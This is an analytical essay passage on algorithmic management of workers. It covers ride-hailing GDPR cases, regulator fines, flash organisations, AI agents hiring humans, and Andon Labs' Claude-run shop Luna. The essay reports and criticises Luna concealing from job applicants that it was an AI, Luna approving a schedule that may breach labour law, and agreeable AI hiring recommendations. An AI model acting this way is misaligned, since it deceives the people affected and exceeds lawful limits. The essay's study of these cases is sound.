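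This is some of the best evidence on the platforms' side, but the experiment measured only the effect of believing that a machine was in charge. Both groups got their work by the same rule, so the result does not show whether an algorithm allocates work better than a manager does. The workers considered the machine fair although they had no way to check, and they would presumably have considered a biased one fair too.

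In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency a list of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists, which replaced managers' discretion in matching cases to analysts, reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The researchers also randomly attached suggested completion dates to cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 points, nearly as much as the algorithm had lowered it. Handling legal files is very different from driving, and a driver's skill probably matters less to which trip she should get. Still, the result counts against any general claim that software assigns work better.

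Workers can also feel fairly treated when they are paid less. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes a workplace built in the video game Minecraft, where 382 people did repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture of the two. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet the workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer. A platform could therefore underpay people without many complaints, so the calm in the Alibaba warehouse is weak evidence that software treats workers well. Ratings may also distort the work. In the online experiment in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, people who expected an AI to rate them produced more, but at lower quality.

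None of these experiments put anyone's livelihood at risk. The best evidence about removal from the apps comes from courts and regulators, because drivers who lost their accounts forced the companies to describe how they had made the decision.

### The drivers who went to court in Amsterdam

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases about ride-hailing drivers. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers get their data, had brought the cases in support of a driver in Portugal and members of a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU).

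- Four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for alleged fraud.
- Six British drivers asked Uber for their personal data. They also wanted to know how it matched trips, set upfront prices and averaged ratings, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling.
- Three British drivers asked the ride-hailing company Ola for their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", and for an explanation of how it shared out trips, as WageIndicator records.

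All three relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Article 22 protects people from decisions that a computer makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15 entitles them to learn about the logic behind such a decision.

Uber replied that people had made the final decision to remove the four drivers. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports Uber's description of the process, in which software called ERAF checked accounts against dozens of rules for signs of fraud. Two members of Uber's risk team then reviewed each flagged account, and their protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information. Both had to agree before Uber removed anyone, according to De Clercq. A lower court had accepted Uber's description in 2021 and found "meaningful human intervention".

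The appeal judges wanted to know what the two reviewers had done. For three of the drivers, Uber could not explain how the reviewers had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no sign that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. It ruled that the software alone had made the decisions and that Uber had broken Article 22. The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him in person before closing his account, so the court thought it plausible that a human had really intervened.

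Uber's procedure therefore passed for one driver and failed for three, and the difference was whether a reviewer had heard anything beyond the software's evidence against the driver. This test is more useful than counting the people involved in a decision, but it is imperfect because an employee can hold an interview and ignore every answer. The court was also judging what Uber could prove, and the reviewers may have done more than that. The rulings on Article 22 did not settle whether the three drivers had cheated.

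Uber had also refused to explain its decisions, arguing that fraudsters and competitors could exploit the details. The court rejected this argument because the exception Uber relied on covers copies of personal data and does not let a company conceal the existence of automated decisions. Uber had to tell the three drivers which factors had counted against them and how much weight each had at an aggregate level, so that they could challenge the result. In the data case, Uber had a month to hand over the records in a machine-readable form, which excluded PDFs, or face a penalty.

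The rulings reached well beyond dismissal. According to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the decisions found to be automated included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for fraud. The rulings went further than the 2021 judgments, which Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, had hailed as the first in which a court recognised a GDPR right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision.

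Getting the explanation took longer. By October 2023 Uber had sent two of the drivers only further details of the human review, which the appeal court had dismissed. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that a district judge ordered the company to pay the drivers €584,000, equal to 146 days at the rate of €4,000 set for each further day of delay. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving an insight into its "business and revenue model". The union had backed the drivers and is hardly neutral, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an EU agency's record, gives the same figures.

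### What regulators found

A driver who sues has to find a lawyer and wait for years, but a regulator can inspect the system itself and look at everyone it affects. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did this with Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy. It opened the case after a courier died in a road accident during a delivery and the platform deactivated his account. Garante Privacy (2024) records inspections in December 2022 and early 2023, and another of the couriers' app in July 2023.

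In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. Eurofound (2024) notes that the company sent couriers standardised messages when it blocked or deactivated their accounts. *Foodinho faces EUR5 million Italian GDPR fine* (MLex, 2024) reports that it also tracked their location outside working hours, used their biometric data, passed data to third parties without telling them and gave them no way to contest automated decisions. The Garante ordered Foodinho to give couriers access to a person who could intervene in the algorithm's decisions, and to delete the biometric data within 30 days.

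Foodinho did not contest the order. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that the company chose to pay a reduced fine and got an extra 90 days to make the changes because they were technically complex. The full fine is about €143 per courier. The Garante had already fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021 over the algorithms it used to manage couriers, which evidently did not deter it from committing similar breaches. JD Supra describes a €2.5 million fine on Deliveroo in the same year for being unclear about how its algorithms assigned orders and shifts.

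In August 2026 the Dutch authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000, over suspensions and removals between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, lists temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent ones for low ratings, all with a "complete absence of human intervention". By PPC Land's (2026) calculation, the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

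Uber is appealing. It says its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. The authority disagrees about the low-rated drivers, and outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports Uber's statement that it stopped the automatic fraud suspensions in 2021 and ratings-based removals in 2022. Uber's current policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension.

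### The platforms' case

The companies can make a good case for managing drivers with software. It is fast, applies the same rules to everyone and catches cheating, and drivers who dislike it can log off.

Speed is a strong reason to automate matching, because no office of dispatchers could pair thousands of passengers with drivers every few seconds, but it is a weak reason to automate dismissal. Uber argued that the Dutch fine was disproportionate because the company had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. A single employee could have reviewed those cases, which came to about one every three days. The figure leaves out temporary suspensions, where speed matters more because a driver running a scam can continue while somebody reads the file. But an honest driver who is suspended loses income immediately, so a quick suspension is easier to defend if a person reviews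 it soon afterwards.

The Alibaba experiments suggest that workers value consistency, and a machine can be free of a supervisor's grudges. But a rule that treats every late parcel alike will penalize whoever is assigned the locked buildings, as Normandin says happened to him. The Peruvian managers also seem to have known things about their cases or staff that the algorithm didn't account for.

Fraud harms the companies and the passengers who pay for detours, but even accurate software will flag many innocent drivers when cheats are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 drivers cheat, and the software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It flags 900 cheats and 990 honest drivers, so more than half of the flagged drivers are innocent. Reviewers who confirm every flag will dismiss all 990. To identify the honest drivers, reviewers need information the software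 did not have, such as a driver's explanation that a road was closed. Companies have some reason to keep their thresholds secret, since publishing them would help cheats stay just below them. The Amsterdam court's order largely avoids this problem, because a driver can learn that detours counted heavily against her without learning how long a detour must be to trigger a flag.

Drivers are also free to log off, and some value this enough that they supported Uber in court when a Dutch trade union argued that its drivers were employees. Eurofound (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to rule that all Uber drivers were employees. But a driver who still owes money on her car can't easily log off in a bad week, and being free to do so doesn't help her contest a closed account.

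## Projects cut into small tasks for online workers

People who do small jobs online often know much less about what their work is for than a ride-hailing driver, who has the passenger in the car. *Ubiquitous Human Computing* (Zittrain, 2008) lists some of the jobs then offered on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's market for such work. One was to highlight the pavement at bus stops in photographs of city streets, and the lowest-paid jobs paid a cent. A worker could do hundreds of these jobs without learning who wanted them or why.

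Software can also join many separate jobs into one large project, and the usual tool for this is the task graph.

### How a task graph works

Suppose a company wants a simple phone app and splits the work among four strangers.

| Task | Hours | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| A. Draw the screens | 4 | nothing |
| B. Build the database | 6 | nothing |
| C. Program the screens | 5 | A |
| D. Connect the parts and test them | 3 | B and C |

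On a diagram, arrows would run from A to C, from B to D and from C to D. A task can start once all the tasks it depends on have finished. If task $j$ starts at hour $s_j$ and takes $d_j$ hours, then task $i$ starts at $s_i = \max_j (s_j + d_j)$, taken over all the tasks that $i$ depends on. Task C therefore runs from hour 4 to hour 9. The database is ready at hour 6, but D can't start until C is finished, so the app is finished at hour 12. Saving an hour on the drawings would finish the app an hour earlier, but a faster database programmer would make no difference.

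A coordinator can do this calculation, advertise each task when it falls due and send the finished drawings to whoever programs the screens. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* describes such a system for experts hired online. Its teams worked on jobs such as film animation and course development, and took half as much work time as teams that managed themselves.

The method works only if somebody knows all the tasks in advance. If the testers find at hour 11 that users can't follow the screens, somebody has to redo A and C and perhaps add tasks that aren't in the graph. When researchers at Stanford gave flash teams open-ended projects, the teams kept failing because nobody could plan the whole job at the start.

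### Flash organisations

In *Flash Organizations*, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues (2017) tried organizing online workers like a company instead, with roles, teams and bosses, and let them revise the plan as they went. Their web platform, Foundry, is built around roles, as on a film set, where a camera operator and a sound recordist who have never met can work together because each knows what the other's job involves.

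To fill a role, the project leader describes it and links it to a skill listed on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Foundry emails everyone on a list of freelancers who have passed a test in that skill. The first to respond has ten minutes to read the details and accept or decline. The recruit then gets a short walkthrough of the organisation's purpose, her place in it and the tasks before and after hers. When she submits her work, the person one level above her accepts it or sends it back with comments.

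The method for changing the plan comes from version control, which programmers use to edit shared code. Any member could copy the current plan, edit the copy and send it one level up the hierarchy for review. The edit could add a task, extend a deadline or rearrange the hierarchy. Each proposal appeared in a chat channel that all members could read. If the reviewer accepted it, Foundry merged it into the main plan and hired people for any new roles. If two edits conflicted, for example because a worker had revised a task that someone else had deleted, the reviewer resolved the conflict.

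The researchers recruited three leaders from outside their team and gave each a budget and six weeks. A medical student wanted a tablet app for ambulance crews to send a patient's details ahead to the hospital. A group of game designers wanted a storytelling card game, and an employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a web portal for planning client workshops. The three projects used 93 workers, who completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours.

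| | Ambulance app | Card game | Workshop portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $46,191 | $6,650 | $36,604 |
| Median time for an automatic hire | 13 min 40 s | 12 min 30 s | 15 min 13 s |
| Changes to the plan | 335 | 113 | 118 |
| Share from leaders | 7.2% | 21.2% | 66.9% |
| Share from team leads | 92.8% | 47.8% | 17.9% |
| Share from other workers | 0% | 31.0% | 15.3% |

Much of the work was not in the original plan. The card game's leaders hired 12 poets to write a verse for each card, found that the tone varied too much, and hired another poet to make it consistent. With a week left, they decided to add a phone app and recruited a new team to build it. The medical student needed advice on American medical-privacy law, which nobody on Upwork could give, so he hired a web security engineer in Egypt to learn the subject.

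Ordinary workers could propose changes, but by the table's figures they made only 53 of the 566, or 9.4%. The text gives 22.4%, apparently because it swaps their share with the leaders'. Still, a worker who disliked a task could see who had created it and suggest a replacement, which an Uber driver can't do with a fare. Foundry recruited people and passed work along, but human leaders set the goals, and they and their team leads divided the work.

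All three organisations finished on time, and expert reviewers judged the products to be of at least average quality. This shows that a crowd of strangers can do this sort of work, but not that they do it better or more cheaply than an ordinary firm. The study had no ordinary firm for comparison, and the researchers make no such claim. The reported hiring times also make the system look faster than it was. Valentine and colleagues contrast 14 minutes with the 14 to 25 days that traditional employers take, but each freelancer had already done a test task of one to three hours, which an expert reviewed. Accenture helped fund the study and supplied one of the leaders. Some workers complained that the freedom to change the plan had become a substitute for careful planning.

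### People as tools for an AI agent

In a flash organisation, a person decides when the project needs another worker, but an AI agent can also make that decision. Agents already use other programs, for instance to search for flights, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to describe to an agent what a program can do and what input it needs. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes people in a similar format, so that an agent can call on a person as it would call a program.

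Each person's profile covers their capabilities (judgment, creativity and dealing with the outside world), their information (expertise, private knowledge and preferences) and their authority (which decisions they want to keep and what data the agent may use). People fill in their own profiles by answering eight multiple-choice questions, two of them about authority. In a sample profile, a traveller named Alice leaves most decisions to the AI but makes the major ones herself and shares only the minimum information.

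The agent splits the job into smaller and smaller steps and assigns each one to itself or to the person. It gives the person any step that needs something it lacks, such as a creative idea, a private fact or a permission. The agent then asks the person, waits for the reply and updates its list.

Tang and colleagues tested Human Tool on 32 people, half of whom planned trips and half of whom outlined stories. Each person did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with Human Tool and one with an ordinary AI assistant that used the same model. The travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy with Human Tool and 72.7% without it. An AI grader gave the stories 68.4 points with Human Tool and 58.6 without it, and human raters also preferred the Human Tool versions. The story writers reported about a fifth less mental effort with Human Tool. For the travel planners, the drop in effort was too small to rule out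 chance.

It is unclear from the experiment which part of Human Tool helped. The system had a profile of the user, but it also worked through the task in order and asked questions at each stage. Participants credited this step-by-step guidance. An assistant that asked good questions without a profile might have done as well. Some participants also felt "carried along".

A more serious limit is that the agent called only on its own users, who knew what the trip or story was for and would have wanted it to turn out well. A hired stranger may not know the goal or the other steps, and a questionnaire about her general trust in AI can't show whether she consents to a particular job.

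An agent may call a person because somebody needs to take responsibility for a decision. This is reasonable when Alice chooses between a cheap flight and a comfortable one, since she will be on the plane. But if an agent paid a stranger perhaps a few dollars to approve a decision they could not assess, the stranger would become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

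### Marketplaces where agents hire strangers

AI agents can now hire strangers, at least in principle, through RentAHuman, a website that opened on 1 February 2026. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates, and agents hire them to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that the company claims more than 776,000 sign-ups.

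Independent counts of the work on offer are much smaller. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected the 303 listings public on 20 February, of which 99 came through channels built for software. One account had posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation, but a person running a simple script could have done the same. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 requests for work at the end of May. The labels attributed 676 of them to humans and 72 to agents or bots, which posted under only 20 names. Two rival sites had one listing between them.

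Neither count proves that an AI agent decided on its own to hire anyone. The labels come from users or the platform, and in February the site labelled 300 of the 303 listings "human", including all 99 that came through the software channels. Pay is uncertain too. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. The company's profile at Y Combinator, the start-up investor, lists live projects including an AI-managed laundromat, where an agent might direct people daily instead of buying single tasks.

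YeckehZaare mainly studied the evidence that workers have to supply. Nearly half of the listings required action in the physical world, and 31% required proof of identity. A worker may therefore have to prove her identity to a client with no reliable way to find out whether that client is a person, a company or a program.

### Work with a hidden purpose

Zittrain, a scholar of internet law, saw the moral problem in dividing projects this way long before agents could hire anyone. Someone considering a career at a tobacco company can weigh what the company does. Even a conscript, who has no choice about serving, can see how his work affects the world. An online worker who isn't told what project her task belongs to can't judge its purpose, so she can't choose which goals her intelligence will serve. Zittrain regards this as a harm to her dignity that decent pay would not remove.

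In his most extreme examples, people do not know that they are working. Spammers offered free pornography to anyone who typed in the letters from a distorted image. The image came from a website that used such puzzles to block automated programs, and the answers let the spammers post there.

Online workers have a stronger complaint about not knowing the purpose of their tasks when the client knows it and doesn't tell them. A sceptic could reply that most workers have always been partly unaware of what their work is for, and Zittrain himself compares online tasks to the assembly line. A steelworker, for example, doesn't know whether her steel will end up in a bridge or a tank, but her employer may not know either.

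Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used AI to help Air Force analysts sort drone video and choose targets. The Intercept (2019) obtained emails showing that in October 2017 Google sent satellite images for the project to CrowdFlower. The company, later renamed Figure Eight, ran one of the largest platforms for small online tasks. Its workers labelled the objects in the images, and Google used the labels to train software to tell buildings, trees and other things apart. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. He said clients could reveal themselves but mostly stayed anonymous.

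A former worker told The Intercept that people on the platform usually got some reason for a task, such as helping machines recognise a product. Such a reason can be true and still leave out what matters to the worker.

When Google's own employees found out about Maven, several resigned, many protested, and executives announced that they would not renew the work. The project continued, and a later report in The Intercept (2019) describes a handover to a new contractor. Pleskow had heard of no complaints from the labellers. They may not have minded, or they may never have learned that the images they had labelled were for Maven. Some would presumably have been glad to help the military. Zittrain's argument doesn't depend on Maven being wrong, because the secrecy kept supporters and opponents alike from deciding whether to take part.

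### Whether the worker is responsible

An uninformed labeller helped to build the software, so she is part of the cause of what it does, though her part may be tiny. If five people label each image and the software takes the majority answer, removing one labeller will usually change nothing. Every labeller could use this as an excuse, but Thompson rejects excuses of that form.

Her ignorance is a better excuse, though by Thompson's standard it fails if she was negligent, which depends on what she could see. Photographs of a high street give her no reason to ask questions. Pictures of buildings and vehicles from above give her some reason, although map-makers and disaster-relief agencies also need such pictures labelled. A listing that requires her to pose as someone else and keep it secret gives her a very strong reason. Mehta and Deshkumar found a number of listings with warning signs this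 plain, and they worry that workers may unknowingly become accessories to fraud.

The duty to ask should therefore grow with the warning signs and the harm that the work could do, but it should also take into account the pay a worker loses by asking. Suppose each image takes 20 seconds and pays 5 cents, or $9 an hour. Ten minutes spent looking into the client costs her $1.50, the pay for 30 images. That is too much to expect for a single image, but it is only 3% of the $50 she would earn from a batch of a thousand. The small size of each task is therefore a poor excuse for not asking when she does thousands of them.

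However, a labeller on Figure Eight could have asked who the client was and received no answer, and if she had refused all anonymous work, she would have had little left to do. A client's silence is weak evidence of wrongdoing where most clients are silent. A labeller who saw nothing alarming, or who asked and got a plausible reply, does not seem to me to deserve blame for Maven. Google knew the purpose and chose not to tell her, so any objection to how the labels were used should be directed mainly at Google and the Defense Department, while Figure Eight is responsible for a system that made the concealment routine.

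### What disclosure would cost

Zittrain proposes that those who use this labour should tell workers what their work is for and let them opt out. He also wants workers to be able to take their reputations with them between platforms, which would make it easier to leave a platform if they object to its clients. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that workers should have a right to know what they are working on, especially when it is morally or politically controversial.

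Telling workers what a project is for would mainly reduce operators' secrecy and their supply of labour. A client with an unreleased product has a fair reason to withhold its name, but it could state the field of use, such as "military" or "advertising", and keep the rest confidential. Some workers would then decline. If a quarter of 1,000 labellers opted out of a 12-day job, the other 750 would need 16 days, or the client would have to pay more to attract replacements. The delay or expense is real, but much of it would come from losing people who would have refused such work earlier had they known its purpose. A client may also fear that hostile workers will stay and mislabel images on purpose, but it can partly guard against this by comparing several people's answers.

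The explanation takes little time. Foundry's walkthrough took under five minutes, while the median task took about three hours. A labeller would need to read a line about the field of use once per project, not once per image.

Disclosure is harder when an agent splits a project among people who never meet, because each step can look harmless. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on their 303 listings and report that the rules flagged 52, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after studying those same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that filters need to check combinations of steps that look harmless on their own. A marketplace can do this better than a worker because it has access to everything an account has posted, while the worker sees only one job. The same review treats liability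 as an open question when an agent's instructions turn out to be unlawful or dangerous.

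## An AI agent that manages a shop and its staff

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has AI agents run real businesses to see how they fail. It gave one agent, Luna, a permanent staff. Since 1 April 2026, Luna has managed Andon Market, a small shop in the city's Cow Hollow district that sells books, candles, prints and games. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Andon signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit.

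Luna is one of Anthropic's Claude language models, connected to email, a phone line, the shop's security cameras, the card and a memory of past notes. It chose the stock, the prices and the opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Shop assistants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon is therefore the operator, Luna is the coordinator and the assistants are the team members.

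Luna's goal was to make a profit, but Andon Labs never expected one. The lab's own purpose, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), is to expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm. The shop had not made a profit by August. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* puts its bank balance at $61,186, down from $100,000 five months earlier. The rent is $7,500 a month, so five months of rent would explain nearly all of the $38,814 drop, if it was paid from that account.

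*On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, gives Luna's account of how much it does alone. According to the post, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, orders and staff schedules, most of them without human input, and sends requests to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. The post replied to someone who had asked for logs separating human from AI decisions. Such logs would be better evidence than a language model's description of its own independence.

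### Hiring and watching the staff

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of five to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It rejected computer science and physics students because they had no experience in shops. By August it had hired three people, one of whom spoke to Pirate Wires (2026).

The job advertisement did not mention that the manager was an AI. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that when an applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied "I'm an AI. I have no face!" Luna did not always tell people who didn't ask. It explained that mentioning the AI in the listing would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants". But if the fact would deter some applicants, it mattered to their choice and should have been in the listing. Leaving it out brought them to interviews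 they might otherwise have declined. Zittrain makes the same complaint about online work with a hidden purpose.

Once people were at work, Luna could look at still images from a camera in the shop. Claw Times, a minor site relaying an NBC News report, reports that Luna saw an assistant using a phone during a slow hour and then tightened the phone rules in the employee handbook. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, said that this felt "dystopian". A human manager might have done the same, but one on the shop floor would also have seen that there were no customers to serve and might have let it go.

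The staff couldn't always act without their manager. In June, two visitors from a Boston psychiatry department tried to buy something while Luna, the AI manager, was offline. Customers usually made purchases by picking up a blue telephone and speaking to Luna. According to The Next Web, the shop assistant could not accept cash, a card or an online payment, because nobody had authorised the staff to take money. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. A shop assistant can normally sell a mug when the manager is out, but the design of this job had removed that agency.

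Andon, not Luna, legally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The company promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (Fortune, 2026), but added "for now". A second program continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts people at Andon if Luna breaks a rule. They can then step in through Slack, a workplace messaging service. This puts them on the loop, like the dispatcher with her 200 vans, but they have only three shop workers to watch and far more time to notice a problem.

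### A dismissal in seven steps

On 14 August 2026 Andon announced in a post, *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire*, that Luna had decided to dismiss one of the assistants for repeated lateness. As far as the company knew, no AI boss had fired a human employee before. The fullest account of the steps comes from TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises a report on the post by the technology magazine The Decoder. The rough sequence below combines that account with details from The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

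1. Six days before hiring the worker, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal.
2. The handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory, in Andon's description.
3. The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and on one of them, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the 17 and let the other 11 pass. The worker also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.
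4. People at Andon told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the handbook and the grounds for a dismissal. Luna found its rule and proposed only a reminder or a warning.
5. Andon replied that there had already been several formal conversations with the worker, including a written warning, and asked Luna to consider whether this was really the right person for the job.
6. Luna went back over the whole record and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
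7. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and chose dismissal. Luna had advised that it was best done in a conversation, so a human told the worker.

An AI agent can lose track of a document it has written because a language model works from a limited amount of text at a time. Older text has to be stored elsewhere, and the agent will fetch it only if something in the current text suggests that it should. A message from a shop assistant who is running late doesn't mention a handbook, so it may not prompt the agent to look for one. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* notes that Andon blames poor memory for many of Luna's mistakes. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in.

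Press reports disagree about which model made the decision. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Andon's announcement on social media, which NDTV reproduces, names Claude Opus 4.8. Luna was running on a third model, Claude Fable 5, when it dealt with another late arrival in July. A shop assistant had warned that they would be half an hour late, then went silent and opened the shop after 91 minutes. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the incident as "no issue". Different models therefore fill the role of Luna in turn. The handbook and notes are meant to give the staff the same manager from one month to the next, and little else carries over when the notes fail.

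The reports conflict more seriously over earlier warnings. The Next Web writes that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. According to The Star, Luna routinely forgave the lateness. TechFeed mentions the written warning in the fifth step, but also reports Andon's finding that its two AI managers, Luna and one in Stockholm, had given no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. These statements can all be roughly true if the written warning was about something else, such as the company card, or came from somebody at Andon.

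The difference affects whether the dismissal was fair. If 17 of 23 shifts were late, at most six were on time, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If the first three were unexcused and fell within a month, Luna's policy called for a written warning then, which would have left the worker at least 14 shifts to improve. If no such warning came, the worker had good reason to think that lateness was acceptable, and was then dismissed under a rule that nobody had been enforcing.

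### Who decided

Andon attributes the decision to Luna, while admitting that it was "one where we had to remind her to act". The attribution has some merit, because Luna wrote the rule, chose which facts to put in its recommendation, and could have stuck to a warning when Andon asked again. Andon did not tell Luna to recommend dismissal.

But Andon had raised the subject, supplied the information that changed the recommendation, and asked a leading question. An employee whose boss rejects a first proposal and asks whether somebody is "really the right fit" will usually guess what the boss wants, and language models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to. The lab could have tested this by giving Luna the same facts and asking whether dismissal would be too harsh. If Luna had then proposed the two-week plan, the verdict would have depended more on the question than on Luna's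 assessment of the worker.

Andon also made the final decision, with Luna as an adviser whose memo needed two rounds of comments. Luna had offered two options, and Andon, which could have picked either, picked the harsher one. Andon also judged the firing on its merits. According to News Anyway, Petersson told Business Insider that the lab would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical, but saw no need to "because the firing was warranted".

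This was a more substantial human review than three of Uber's drivers got. The Amsterdam court found no sign that Uber's reviewers had added anything to the software's decision, whereas Andon's staff had more information about the case than Luna had. The court also considered whether the drivers had been asked to explain themselves, and it is unclear whether anybody asked the worker to explain the late arrivals.

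Andon's staff could do this because they were not relying on Luna's paperwork. A reviewer with only the formal record would have seen six late arrivals in 23 shifts, or about one in four, when the true figure was nearly three in four. Suppose a chain had 500 shops like this one, with 1,500 assistants each working four shifts a week. If one in ten assistants came up for dismissal in a year, there would be about three cases a week. A small office could read every case, but it could not check the 6,000 attendance entries the software would write each week, which would be its main evidence in those cases. The chain could therefore have a human review every dismissal and still dismiss people based on records that no human had checked.

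Most headlines attributed the decision to the AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) states that the AI fired the worker and that the AI's decisions led directly to significant financial harm. Software wrote the summary, and the monitor carries a warning that its contents are not the OECD's official views. The entry leaves out the lab's prompts and its review, and its title suggests that the firing caused the losses, which no other account supports. This reverses Elish's moral crumple zone, because the technology was given the blame, or the credit, for something its owners had done. Andon was open about its part, but another company could use the same headline to avoid an argument with a former employee.

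### What other models did with the same file

To find out whether the decision to dismiss was specific to one model, Andon replayed it three times with each of seven models. According to TechFeed, four of the seven recommended dismissal every time. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never did, and Andon gave no reason for the difference. The other two must each have recommended it at most twice, which puts the total between 12 and 16 of the 21 runs. Andon concluded that the most capable models would generally have agreed with Luna and that weaker ones were more hesitant. Someone on social media then predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering its users, would not fire anyone. Andon tested it too, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

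Three runs per model are too few to say much about any single model. One that recommended dismissal 80% of the time would have about an even chance ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$) of doing so in all three runs. The replays also started from a case that people had already identified as a problem, so they are evidence about what models recommend when somebody asks about a dismissal. They don't show whether any of the seven would have noticed the lateness in the ninth shift without being asked.

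Petersson told Business Insider that the experiment had not shown an AI boss to be more ruthless than a human one, and that a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner. In The Star, however, he warned that companies increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that giving such models the power to fire people might lead to a future that humans don't want. The results are compatible with both views, since today's AI managers may be too passive even as each new generation of models becomes more likely to fire people, though one worker's case is not enough to establish that trend.

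The staff seem to have found Luna lax. "It's the easiest job I've ever had," the assistant told Pirate Wires, and he described his manager as "a damn near non-entity". He was not upset about his colleague's removal, because the colleague had been unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more that Luna wasn't making money. Luna and its Stockholm counterpart approved all 26 requests for time off. Such readiness to agree can harm workers if it overrides their legal protections. Luna also approved a seven-day working week for one person, which may have broken California labour law, and Andon, as the employer, would have been liable for any breach.

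The same habit appeared in the search for a replacement. There were several reasons to be cautious about one applicant, including frequent job changes, which the models interpreted as broad experience. All 21 replays recommended hiring. When Andon reminded the models of the problems with the dismissed worker, 18 of the 21 wanted to check references first. Luna could not reach any of the referees but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring, as did 17 of the 21 replays. Luna had run the whole process, but Andon finally made one confirmed reference a condition of hiring. Nobody could confirm one, so the applicant did not get the job.

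### A café in Stockholm

Mona, Andon's second agent with a human staff, has run a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026. It uses Google's Gemini model, as the Associated Press reports in PBS's *The barista is human*, and handles hiring, stock and most other matters while human baristas make and serve the coffee. Daily Sabah reports sales of a little over $5,700 and less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000, though much of the spending went on setting up.

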